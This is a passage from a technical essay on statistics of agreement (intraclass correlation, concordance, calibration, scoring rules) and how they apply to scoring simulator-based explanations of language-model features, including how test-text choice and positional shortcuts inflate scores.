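The related family of statistics comes from psychology, where people often do the measuring. Several judges rate the same patients or essays, and the researcher wants to know how far to trust the ratings. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is typically the share of the total variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. The researcher chooses whether the total includes variation from judges' habits of giving high or low marks, and this choice can change the result greatly.

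Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, demonstrated this with four judges who each rated six targets. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the ratings:

| Target | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 |

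The judges mostly agree on which targets are better. Every judge gives target 5 their highest mark, which Judge 3 also gives to target 3. But Judge 1 is far more generous than Judge 2, whose highest mark is lower than Judge 1's lowest.

An analysis of variance splits the variation in the ratings into three sources. The variance is about 2.56 for differences between targets, 5.24 for differences between judges' averages, and 1.02 for everything else. The two main versions of the ICC are then

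consistency = 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) = 0.71

absolute agreement = 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02) = 0.29

Unlike the consistency version, the absolute-agreement version includes the differences between judges' averages. The same 24 ratings are therefore fairly reliable or quite unreliable, depending on whether it matters that some judges are stricter.

Shrout and Fleiss describe six forms of the ICC, two for each of three study designs. One of the two is for a single judge's rating and the other is for the average of several judges' ratings. Averaging four judges raises the consistency figure to 0.91 and the absolute-agreement figure to 0.62. The lowest of the six figures, 0.17, is for designs in which every target has a different set of judges, so the judges' strictness can't be separated from random error. Shrout and Fleiss complain that many researchers don't report which form they used, even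 though the choice can change the result from 0.17 to 0.91 on these data.

In their scheme, the choice between consistency and agreement depends on whether the judges are a sample from a larger population or the only judges of interest. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, reviewed the forms again. Their notation makes the choice explicit by marking each two-way form with a C for consistency or an A for absolute agreement, for either kind of judge. Statistical software now commonly offers the choice in these terms.

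With only two series, such as predictions and real activations, the consistency ICC for a single rating becomes very simple. It is Lin's formula without the squared difference of the means:

consistency ICC = 2 cov(a, p) / (sₐ² + sₚ²)

Simulator A gets 0.80, B gets 0.90 and C gets 0.74. A's absolute-agreement ICC is 0.69, nearly the same as its CCC, and the difference shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

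A's 0.80 shows that "consistency" in this sense is stricter than correlation: it ignores a constant shift but still penalizes a change of scale, because it assumes that all the judges use the same units. A measure for simulators should arguably do the opposite, because doubling may only change the units, while a shift moves the zero point. We therefore can't simply use the psychologists' middle option as a compromise between r and the CCC.

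### When a judge's strictness doesn't matter

Psychologists disagreed about whether measuring consistency was legitimate. According to Shrout and Fleiss, Bartko advised in 1976 that consistency was never appropriate for judges and that reliability should mean agreement. Algina objected in 1978, and Bartko repeated his position without directly answering the criticism. Shrout and Fleiss called Bartko's blanket restriction unwarranted and potentially misleading.

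Their counterexample is a study in which one judge rates everybody and the researcher correlates the ratings with another variable, such as income. If the judge is strict, every rating is too low by the same amount, and the correlation with income doesn't change. The researcher needs to know how much random error the ratings contain, which the consistency ICC measures. An absolute-agreement ICC would make the ratings look less reliable than they are for this purpose.

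When each judge rates a different group of people, the right measure depends on how the researcher analyzes the ratings. If the researcher combines all the ratings in one analysis, differences in the judges' strictness add to the error, so absolute agreement is the right measure. If the researcher analyzes each judge's group separately and then pools the results, those differences drop out again and consistency is enough.

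The same reasoning applies to explanations. In the standard procedure, a researcher scores each feature separately and never compares predictions for different features, so it makes no difference if the simulator predicts too high for some features and too low for others. Such errors would matter if the researcher used the predictions to decide which of several features is most active on a given token, because a feature with inflated predictions would be chosen too often.

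### All these coefficients depend on the sample

Bland and Altman's complaint that r rises with the spread of the patients also applies to its rivals. Barnhart and colleagues demonstrate it with four plots in which the measurement error is fixed and the people differ by increasing amounts. The ICC and the CCC are 0 in the first plot, where everyone has the same true value, and then rise to 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97. The instruments don't improve at all. In the simplest case, with no bias and two equally precise instruments, both coefficients equal

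d / (d + 1)

where d is the variance between people divided by the variance of the measurement error. A coefficient of 0.80 means that d is 4, and 0.97 means that it is about 32.

The way researchers recruit patients can considerably change the spread of the values they measure, and therefore the correlation. Bland and Altman discuss a comparison of ultrasound estimates of a baby's weight with the actual weight at birth. The sample included many more small babies than usual, and birthweight had a standard deviation of 1,050 grams, compared with 560 in an unselected British sample. Suppose the ultrasound estimates have no bias and a random error with a standard deviation of 300 grams. Their correlation with the true weight would be 0.96 in the study's sample and 0.88 in the unselected one. Researchers often have good reason to include extreme cases, to see how an instrument behaves over its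 whole range, but the resulting correlation doesn't apply to ordinary patients.

The spread of the sample also determines how much a fixed bias lowers the CCC. With the 990 extra silent tokens, simulator A's CCC falls from 0.67 to 0.16, for the same reason that its R² fell so much. The CCC for a sparse feature therefore depends strongly on how many silent tokens the evaluator includes.

Barnhart and colleagues propose a coefficient that depends less on how widely the subjects vary. It compares the disagreement between two methods with the disagreement between repeated readings from the same method, and it is close to 1 if the two are about equal. For two goniometers, devices that measure joint angles, the CCC was 0.94 but the new coefficient was only 0.29. The people measured varied so widely that the CCC was high even though the devices differed from each other by more than either device's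 own repeat error. For three ways of imaging a narrowed neck artery, the CCC was 0.60 and the new coefficient was 0.74.

The second result is limited evidence of agreement, because two of the three imaging methods were so erratic that repeated readings of the same artery could differ by about 65 points. Repeat error that large makes it easy for methods to look interchangeable. When Barnhart and colleagues took the most repeatable method as the reference, the coefficient fell to 0.17. They warn that researchers should first check that the repeat error is acceptable. The coefficient is useless for features, because a network given the same text computes essentially the same activation each time, and any imperfect simulator would score 0 against a reference with no repeat error.

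Dependence on spread is a defect for some uses of a measurement but not for others. An error of 40 liters per minute hardly matters for telling apart people whose peak flows range from 178 to 656, but matters a great deal if they all lie between 400 and 450. A psychologist who wants a test to distinguish people therefore has good reason to use a coefficient that reflects how much they differ. A doctor treating one patient needs to know the size of the error in liters per minute, however much the people in the study differ.

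### The psychometric defense of correlation

Many measurements in psychology have no natural units. A score of 30 on a vocabulary test doesn't count anything outside the test, and the test's designers could have doubled it by giving two points per question. To check whether the test is valid, a psychologist might compare its scores with teachers' ratings on a five-point scale. It makes no sense to ask whether a score of 30 agrees with a rating of 4, but correlation can show whether pupils with higher scores also tend to get higher ratings. Correlation is usable here because of the properties that Bland and Altman objected to.

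Will Hopkins, a sports scientist, defended correlation and regression in a play, *A Socratic Dialogue on Comparison of Measures* (Hopkins, 2010), adapted from a script for a conference session in which Altman was the other contributor. In the play, Socrates wants to know how much the oarsmen of Athens train. He can ask them, which is easy but inaccurate, or have their slaves keep a record, which is close to the truth. Hopkins calls the oarsmen's answers the "practical" measure and the slaves' record the "criterion". He recommends three statistics for comparing them: a regression line that converts the practical measure into the units of the criterion, the typical size of the remaining error, and the correlation.

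The validity correlation shows how much any random error in the oarsmen's reports will weaken the observed relationship between training and performance. Suppose that true training correlates 0.40 with performance, and that the reports correlate 0.75 with true training. If the errors are unrelated to performance, the observed correlation will be 0.40 × 0.75, or 0.30, and dividing by 0.75 recovers the original figure. Linear exaggeration doesn't affect the calculation, so the answer would be the same even if every oarsman reported double his true hours.

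Hopkins also argues that interchangeability is far too demanding. He assumes that differences below a fifth of the standard deviation between people are trivial, and that the practical measure has only random error. For the limits of agreement to include only trivial differences, the correlation would have to be at least 0.995. He considers a validity correlation of 0.75 acceptable for some studies of populations, though not for ranking individuals, and notes that doctors get useful evidence from much less accurate answers.

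The figure of 0.995 depends on Hopkins's own threshold, since Bland and Altman leave the acceptable difference to clinical judgment. Their example of a harmless difference, 10 liters per minute, is even stricter. Under the same assumptions, keeping the flow meters within that limit would require a correlation of about 0.999 among people as varied as their 17 subjects. That seems reasonable for two devices meant to do the same job, but it would be nearly useless as a test of explanations. So few GPT-2 XL neurons had an explanation that scored even 0.8 that practically every explanation would fail, and we couldn't tell which ones were better.

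Hopkins also criticizes the plot of differences against averages. In his simulated data, the oarsmen who report the most training exaggerate the most. The regression shows this, but the difference plot is almost flat. Bland and Altman chose the average because, if both instruments have random error, the difference is correlated with either reading alone even when no real relationship exists. The average avoids this artifact only if the two series have the same standard deviation, which Bland and Altman expect of two measurements of the same thing. The average can fail if one series is exact and the other has all the error.

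Explanation scoring is closer to Hopkins's situation than to Bland and Altman's. The real activations are a criterion because the network computes them, so their values are not in doubt. Bland and Altman were concerned with cases in which neither instrument gives an unquestionably correct reading, and they explicitly set aside comparisons with known quantities. Their point that r ignores bias applies in either case, but their choice of plot depends on whether the correct values are known.

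### When agreement is the right demand

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Bland and Altman accept that correlation gives some information about whether two methods measure the same underlying quantity, which they call validity. They also accept its use for repeated readings by one observer using one method, where there should be no consistent bias, provided that the sample is representative. But they reject the inference that two highly correlated methods can be used interchangeably by a doctor.

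They also recommend regression when the methods have different units. One of their examples is emphysema, a lung disease that radiologists can grade by eye or measure from the density of a scan. Limits of agreement are calculated from differences, and a researcher can't subtract a visual grade from a density. Instead, the researcher fits a line that predicts one measurement from the other and reports a 95% prediction interval around it. If the interval is narrow enough, the new method can replace the old one after conversion. This is close to what Hopkins proposes, and it depends on the fitted line, which somebody has to estimate from cases with both measurements.

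Agreement is therefore the right standard when two values are in the same units and people intend to use one in place of the other. The flow meters meet both conditions, and so do judges who share the marking of one exam. A vocabulary test and a teacher's rating are in different units, and when one strict judge rates everybody, nobody else's marks will replace that judge's, so agreement isn't the right standard in either case. Whether a simulator's predictions need to agree with the real activations depends on how the researcher uses them. Ranking explanations doesn't require a prediction to replace a real activation, but inserting the predictions into the network does, so a prediction twice as large as the real activation is an error in that case.

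## Whether predicted activations have a scale that could agree

If two flow meters report liters per minute and one reads 80 higher than the other, at least one of them is wrong. A simulator's predictions run from 0 to 10, while the real activations can have any range, so a difference between them counts as an error only if the two series could have matched. If they couldn't, most of Bland and Altman's case against correlation doesn't apply to explanations.

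### The 0 to 10 scale belongs to the prompt

The explanation "fires on legal terms" describes a class of inputs and contains no numbers. The explainer couldn't have supplied any in the feature's own units, because the standard procedure rescales the activations before the explainer receives them. Numbers reappear only when a researcher prompts a simulator for predictions, and the prompt sets their range. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* defines 0 as no activation and 10 as very strong activation, without defining "very strong". In vision research, the predictions may not estimate activation at all. For *LINE*, they come from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

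A simulator can predict 8 for a real activation of 0.8 without the explanation being wrong. Another simulator might predict 4 from the same explanation. A measure of agreement would then give the explanation a different score for each simulator, while correlation would give it the same score as long as the two simulators' predictions differed only in scale and offset.

Even explanations that contain numbers have this problem. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe each neuron of an image classifier as a weighted sum of concepts plus a constant. They choose the weights to predict the neuron's activations in its own units. To do so they need to know how much of each concept is present in each image, which they take either from human labels or from a version of SigLIP. For one neuron, the labels led to this explanation:

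2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

SigLIP led to this one:

4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44

The concepts are similar, but the second set of weights is much larger. Oikarinen and Weng noticed the same tendency in many neurons. They think it comes from differences between the two sources of concept estimates, and conclude that researchers need to calibrate the size of the predictions to the simulator. A weight of 3.81 therefore describes the neuron only together with the model that measured "crustacean". This is good evidence for the defense of correlation, since these explanations give their units as explicitly as any could.

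### What an explanation can still imply about level

An explanation without units can still imply something about the feature's baseline. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit the description, which implies that the neuron is inactive on all other inputs.

Correlation can't test this implication. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on two legal terms and 0 on eight other tokens. A simulator predicts 10 and 0 from the explanation "legal terms", and 10 and 3 from the explanation "strongly active on legal terms and weakly active on everything else". Both sets of predictions have a correlation of 1 with the actual activations, although the second is wrong on eight of the ten tokens. Their R² values are 1 and 0.55.

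An explanation can also imply that a feature is strong or rare, and correlation partly reflects both properties. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An explanation that gave both groups the same strength would lower the correlation, which depends on relative strength within a feature. "The token Rolla" and "any populated place" imply very different frequencies, and if the narrower explanation is right, the broader one will produce false alarms that lower its correlation. Correlation ignores only the overall level and the overall spread of the predictions.

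None of the explanations quoted so far from the standard procedure describes a feature's overall level. This is unsurprising, because selecting explanations by correlation does not favor ones that do.

The 0 to 10 scale is also tied to each neuron's maximum activation. The worked examples in OpenAI's simulator prompt show activations from other neurons, which the program rescales by each neuron's own maximum, so 0 means inactive and 10 means as active as that neuron gets. If the simulator follows this convention, its predictions are in tenths of the feature's maximum. We can then convert them by multiplying by the maximum and dividing by ten, which uses only one number from the real activations. The simulator still has to infer from the explanation which inputs would come close to the maximum, but an informative explanation should help.

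### Calibration step by step

Calibration avoids the argument about units by estimating the conversion from data. Oikarinen and Weng give the formulas that Bills and colleagues used. In the notation of the earlier sections, the procedure is:

1. Choose some calibration texts, record the feature's real activations on them, and have the simulator predict the activations from the explanation.
2. Calculate the slope, r × sₐ / sₚ, and the intercept, ā − slope × p̄.
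3. On the texts to be scored, multiply each prediction by the slope and add the intercept.
4. Calculate R² from the converted predictions.

These are the slope and intercept of an ordinary regression of the real activations on the predictions, so they minimize the squared error on the calibration texts. A researcher with another goal might choose a different slope and intercept. For example, Oikarinen and Weng tune both directly when they put predictions back into the network, because that test needs predictions in the same units as the real activations.

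The result depends on which texts are used for calibration. If an evaluator fits a linear calibration for each feature on the same texts that are then scored, R² always equals r², so the reported score measures correlation rather than agreement. The three simulators in the ten-token example then score 1, 0.82 and 0.56. Simulator A, which predicts twice the real value plus 1, moves from last place on raw R² to first, and the ranking again matches the ranking by correlation.

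This version is worse than correlation in two ways. First, squaring removes the sign, so an explanation whose predictions have a correlation of −0.8 with the activations gets an R² of 0.64 through a negative slope. Second, predictions unrelated to the activations still score above zero on average, by chance. Their average R² after fitting is 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of data points. This hardly matters with 640 tokens, but with ten images it is 0.11.

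### Fitting the line on other texts

Oikarinen and Weng avoid the second problem by splitting their images. They use 70% to produce the explanations, 10% to fit each neuron's slope and intercept, and the remaining 20% for scoring, so the calibration has to generalize to new images.

A's R² is still 1 under this design, because the same conversion works everywhere. Simulator C, which predicts 5 on both active tokens and one silent token, can do worse than before. Suppose its calibration text contains no false alarms. The two active tokens have activations of 4 and 6, C predicts 5 for both, and the fitted line leaves its predictions unchanged. On the original ten tokens, C then gets its raw R² of 0.36 instead of 0.56.

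Sparse features make such accidents common. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and activations are independent, 640 random tokens have a 53% chance of containing no active token. The fitted slope is then zero, or undefined if the predictions don't vary. With plenty of calibration text from the same source, however, the held-out R² approaches r². Holding out texts mostly protects against chance fits, and we should expect held-out R² to rank explanations much as correlation does.

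Applying the fitted line to a different corpus is a harder test. Suppose we fit all three simulators on the ten tokens and then score them on a corpus of 1,000 tokens, where the feature's activations are again 4 and 6 on two tokens and 0 on the rest. A still doubles every value and adds 1, B still swaps the two active tokens, and C now has ten false alarms.

| Simulator | Correlation on the new corpus | R², line fitted on the new corpus | R², line carried over |
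|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.16 | −1.29 |

B loses 0.17 because its old line has an intercept of about 0.1, which now produces a small error on each of 998 silent tokens. C's old line converts each predicted 5 to 3.33, which was the average real activation on the tokens where C predicted 5. In the new corpus that average is 0.83, so C does worse than a constant guess.

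This design can also change the ranking. Suppose a fourth simulator predicts twice the real activation in one corpus and exactly the real activation in another, and that both corpora have the same activations as the ten-token example. Its correlation is 1 in each corpus. When the line fitted on the first corpus is applied to the second, the simulator gets an R² of 0.69, while B gets 0.82. Pooling the two corpora would also lower the simulator's correlation, but only to 0.94.

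It is debatable whether a failure like C's is the explanation's fault. An explanation such as "legal terms" may be accurate in court reports but produce many false alarms in novels, where "court" often means something else. That is a limitation if someone intends to use the explanation on novels.

### One line for every feature

All these designs fit a separate line for each feature. The fit takes the feature's overall level from the data, so the explanation can't gain or lose credit for that level. To test whether explanations carry any information about level, an evaluator has to use the same line for every feature.

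The features' activations are in different units, so the evaluator first divides each feature's activations by that feature's maximum and multiplies by ten. The evaluator then fits a single regression line, with one slope and one intercept, to the pooled calibration data for all features. If the simulator always doubles the correct value and adds 1, regardless of the explanation, the shared line removes that error completely, but errors that differ between features remain.

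For example, suppose every feature has the activations of the ten-token example, and the simulator predicts twice the real value for half of the features and half the real value for the others. The correlation is 1 for every feature. With the shared line, the features with doubled predictions get an R² of 0.95 and the others get 0.44. The scores differ because large predictions have the most influence on a pooled regression, so 0.44 doesn't measure the size of the error.

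This is the only design that separates the simulator's general bias from errors specific to a feature. But a specific error could still come from the simulator misinterpreting one explanation. Repeating the test with an unrelated simulator, with its own shared line, would help identify the cause. If both simulators predict far too high for the same feature, the explanation is the more likely cause.

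The maximum is an unreliable basis for a common scale because it depends on a single activation and tends to rise as researchers search more text. If a larger search doubled it, every rescaled activation of the feature would halve, and R² would change even though the explanation and the predictions hadn't. The standard deviation is an alternative. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC (Summarize and Score), a method that generates texts matching an explanation and measures how much more strongly a unit responds to them than to unrelated texts. It reports the difference in standard deviations of the unit's response, so a score of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation for every unit. For sparse features, though, the standard deviation also depends on how much of the sample is text that doesn't activate the feature.

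Oikarinen and Weng also use a shared fit, but theirs involves no neurons. They convert SigLIP's matching scores into probabilities that a concept is present, using an S-shaped curve with two parameters that they fit to human labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They use the same parameters for every concept and neuron. Unlike OpenAI's calibration, this one can change the correlation, because the curve isn't a straight line. It gives the predictions a definite meaning without reference to any neuron, but converting the probabilities to activations still requires a separate line for each neuron.

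### Calibration slope and intercept in clinical prediction

Doctors use statistical models to predict, for example, a patient's risk of a heart attack within ten years. Researchers who test such a model on new patients usually assess how well it ranks patients by risk (discrimination) separately from whether its predicted risks match the observed frequencies (calibration). They report how much correction the predictions would need, rather than correcting them and scoring the corrected version.

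Researchers find the calibration slope by regressing the outcomes on the predictions. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use logistic regression on the log-odds of the predicted risk, and for continuous outcomes such as activations, they can use ordinary linear regression. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low, which is typical of a model that fits its original patients too closely. A slope above 1 means that the predictions vary too little. To find the intercept, researchers often fix the slope at 1, so that the intercept shows only whether predictions are too high or too low on average. In a linear regression, this intercept is the average real value minus the average prediction.

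| Simulator | Slope | Intercept | Intercept with slope fixed at 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.67 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The numbers describe A much better than its R² of −0.95 does. Its correlation is perfect and its predictions need halving.

The slope equals r × sₐ / sₚ, so it depends on correlation as well as scale. B's predictions have exactly the right spread, but its slope is 0.90 because the predictions for the two active tokens are swapped. The prediction of 6 is too high by 2 and the prediction of 4 is too low by 2, but the 6 has more influence on the slope because it is further from the mean. The ratio of the standard deviations, which is 1 for B, measures scale alone.

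A simulator can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 on one token, 6 on another, and 0 on eight others. A simulator predicts 0.8 for five of these tokens, including the one at 4, and 1.2 for the other five, including the one at 6. Each prediction equals the average activation of its group, so regressing the activations on the predictions gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, but the correlation is only 0.10.

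An evaluator could put the features on a common scale, then calculate the average error and the ratio of standard deviations for each one. If the ratios were nearly the same for all features, the scale error would be a consistent bias in the simulator, and it would not matter that correlation leaves it out. If the ratios varied widely, many of the explanations, or the simulator's interpretations of them, would be wrong about how strongly the features activate, and the correlation could be high despite these errors.

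### Scoring the whole predicted distribution

A simulator's expected value for a token can reflect either predicted weak activity or uncertainty about whether the feature is active, and linear calibration can't separate the two. When OpenAI's code converts a distribution to the units of the real activations, it changes the values but keeps their probabilities the same. With a slope of one half, possible values of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, each with the same probability as before.

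A proper scoring rule can assess the probabilities themselves. It is a penalty for probabilistic forecasts, defined so that the true probabilities have the lowest average penalty. Two common ones would suit simulators:

- The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the level that occurred.
- The ranked probability score takes each level from 0 to 9 and compares the predicted probability of an activation at or below that level with 1 if the activation was that low and 0 if it wasn't. It adds up the squared differences, so near misses cost less than distant ones.

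Both need the real activation on the simulator's scale, so the evaluator can again express it in tenths of the maximum. For example, two forecasts could each have an expected value of 1.1. The "weak" forecast gives 10% probability to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2. The "all-or-nothing" forecast gives 89% to 0 and 11% to 10.

| Real level | Squared error of the expected value (both) | Logarithmic, weak | Logarithmic, all-or-nothing | Ranked, weak | Ranked, all-or-nothing |
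|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 79.21 | infinite | 2.21 | 8.65 | 7.92 |

Any measure based on expected values gives the two forecasts the same score. Both scoring rules give the all-or-nothing forecast a better score when the feature is silent or fully active, and the weak forecast a better score when the feature is weakly active.

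The infinite penalties are a practical problem because OpenAI's code keeps only the levels among the simulator's 15 most probable tokens. A level outside those 15 has a recorded probability of zero, even if the simulator gave it some probability. To avoid infinite penalties, an evaluator would have to give every level some minimum probability or use the ranked score, which is always finite.

These rules also reward accurate estimates of how rare a feature is, which correlation can't do when the predictions are constant. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and two simulators can't distinguish those tokens from the rest. One predicts a 1% chance of activity on every token and the other predicts 10%. Their correlations are undefined, but their average logarithmic penalties are 0.056 and 0.127.

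Since most of that penalty comes from silent tokens, a low value doesn't show that an explanation is good. The usual remedy is to divide the simulator's penalty by that of a forecast that always predicts how often the feature reaches each level overall, and subtract the ratio from 1. A simulator scores above zero only if it does better than this forecast.

Some simulators already produce the necessary probabilities. Chen uses a commercial model called Jev, which returns a probability for each of ten ordered levels on every token. Chen scores only the expected level. If a simulator writes out single numbers, as in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a researcher would have to run it many times on the same text to estimate a distribution.

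## How the choice of test texts changes the correlation

A simulator using the same explanation can get a correlation score of 0.17 on one set of texts and 0.72 on another, even though it recognizes the feature equally well in both. A difference in the share of tokens on which the feature is active is enough to cause this. Researchers set that share when they choose the test texts, often without intending to.

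### Random texts rarely activate a feature

An explanation should hold for any text the model reads, which is a reason to test it on random texts. But a sample of 640 random tokens often contains no activation of a rare feature, which leaves the correlation undefined. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues had this problem with GPT-2 XL, whose neurons were active too rarely for random texts to give a representative sample.

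Strong activations are rarer still. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on about 1% of tokens and 20 on one token in 10,000. A simulator that predicts 20 on the strong tokens and 0 on all others has a correlation of 0.90 over the whole corpus, because the strong tokens account for most of the variation. But 94% of samples of 640 random tokens contain no strong token, so the simulator predicts 0 throughout and the correlation is undefined.

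In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues expect small random samples to underestimate the true correlation because a few of their features' activations are far higher than usual (heavy tails). They consider random texts the right test if the sample is large enough.

Some researchers avoid undefined scores by restricting which texts can be drawn at random. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 texts and draws its random test fragments only from those where the feature's activation varies. It skips a feature if fewer than 20 fragments qualify. As a result, the test fragments are not a random sample of the model's inputs, and the average score leaves out the rarest features.

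### Adding the most activating texts

Bills and colleagues added a feature's most activating texts to the random ones to guarantee that the test contains some strong activations. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for using these texts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short explanation that covers all of them, and top-activating texts let researchers check whether the method works apart from that problem.

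The mixture also raises the correlation without any improvement in the simulator. Suppose a feature's activation is always 0 or 1, and that on any text the simulator predicts 1 for 80% of active tokens and 2% of inactive ones.

| Share of tokens that are active | Correct 1s per 10,000 tokens | False alarms per 10,000 tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.47 |
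| 5% | 400 | 190 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 0.79 |

A large random sample might have the share of active tokens in the top row. Replacing half of it with top-activating texts that each have six or seven active tokens out of 64 would raise the share to about 5%. The variance of the real activations would then be nearly 50 times greater, while the simulator would produce about as many false alarms as before. Bland and Altman's complaint that correlation rises with the spread of patients' measurements applies here too.

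Both correlations are correct for the texts they were measured on. The 0.17 is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the explanation to find the feature's activations in ordinary text, because 96% of the tokens that the simulator picks out would be wrong. It is too low as a measure of whether the explanation describes what the feature's strongest texts have in common. However, it is a mistake to report the 0.72 as if it described ordinary text.

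The example assumes that false alarms are equally common in both kinds of text, which is probably too simple, because a text full of legal terms gives a simulator more opportunities to pick the wrong one. The mixture can also lower a score. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* suggests that this can happen when the random fragments must contain some activation. If a feature is active only on clear examples of its concept, those fragments are about the same subject as the top ones, so the simulator has trouble telling the two groups apart.

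Cunningham and colleagues tested how much the mixture affected their results by scoring on random fragments alone. Scores fell significantly, but SAE features still consistently beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers. The mixture had inflated the scores but had not created the reported advantage. Such mixtures are still a questionable basis for a measure, and correlation fails some sanity checks on them that it passes on the full data.

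Testing an explanation on texts from one corpus, whether random or top-activating, does not show how well it would do on a different corpus. Bills and colleagues warn that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because the explanations only describe a correlation.

### Finding the right text but not the right token

In a mixture of top-activating and random texts, the credit that a pooled correlation gives for recognizing the active texts can make up the whole score. Take two texts of four tokens each:

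| | Real activations | Predictions | Correlation within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Random text | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 |

Within each text the predictions are useless, but over all eight tokens the correlation is 0.90.

Chen gives a formula that separates the two kinds of success. Write each real activation as the mean of its text plus a deviation from that mean, and do the same for the predictions. The deviations in any text add up to zero, so the products of deviations and text means cancel. The covariance is therefore the sum of a part from the text means and a part from the deviations, and each variance splits in the same way. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

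r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between the deviations, and r_b is the correlation between the text means, weighted by text length. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between texts rather than within them, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, r_w is 0, r_b is 1 and both shares are 0.9, so the whole score comes from the second term.

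If a simulator makes the same prediction for every token in a text, η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears. Its score is then at most η, which it reaches if it predicts each text's true mean activation.

*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a case in which the choice of test texts changed a comparison. The features came from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The residual stream is the internal state that each layer reads and adds to. When the test mixed top and random fragments, learned features scored no higher on average than the residual stream's own coordinates, but they beat every alternative when the test used only top fragments or only random ones.

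This happened because some coordinates stay high throughout a fragment. Several of them were active in text that consisted mostly of numbers, and GPT-4 explained them with phrases like "numeric values, sequences, and lists". These phrases distinguished the top fragments from the random ones but explained none of the variation within a fragment. The post called the mixed score potentially very misleading. This is a little strong, because an explanation that correctly names the subject of the active texts is still informative, even though it doesn't identify which tokens the feature responds to, which is usually what we want to know.

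### How much a rule can score without reading the explanation

If a simulator's score shows that an explanation is good, a rule that doesn't use the explanation shouldn't match that score. Chen tested this on several public datasets, with rules that use only information about how the test was put together, such as a token's position in its text or which text it belongs to.

One test used 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, with the release's original mixture of top-activating and random texts. GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. Predicting each text's true mean activation for all of its tokens would have scored 0.288, but this is a ceiling and not a fair comparison, since finding the true means requires running the network. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating texts first. A much cruder rule, which predicts 1 for every token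 in those five texts and 0 for everything else, scored 0.227 and did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

GPT-4 didn't see the order of the files, so it can't have used this shortcut. But a pooled correlation of 0.160 gives little information about individual tokens, because one can get a higher one just by knowing which texts the researchers selected for high activation.

The shortcut works better on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and their explanations. For an SAE on GPT-2 small, it stores activating examples as 17-token snippets cut around the feature's strongest activation. In a random sample of 500 features, the activation peaked on the central token in 91.3% of these examples. A rule that predicts 1 for the central token and 0 for the rest had an average correlation of 0.732. Using the explanations, Jev, the commercial model that rates each token on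 a ten-level scale, scored 0.478 on 49 of the features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.386.

These figures suggest that anyone who scores explanations on such snippets risks measuring position. To test whether Jev had benefited, Chen cut out the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways.

| Jev's average correlation | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the center | 0.462 | 0.380 |
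| Peak at a random position | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Centering the peak made almost no difference, but shortening the window raised the score by about 0.08. This is probably because shorter windows have fewer inactive tokens around each active one, and so fewer chances for false alarms. Moving down the rows of the table for the 0-or-1 feature has the same effect.

A simulator trained on the snippets would be more likely to learn the position shortcut. Chen trained a small text model on them without explanations, and it scored 0.438 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained with explanations scored 0.526, so it could reach most of that score without them. On texts without the shortcut, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

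### The same problem in yes-or-no tests

Scoring methods other than correlation also allow shortcuts. Neuronpedia also stores results from "fuzzing", in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. In positive examples, the marked tokens strongly activate the feature. In negative examples, the feature is inactive and the program marks tokens arbitrarily.

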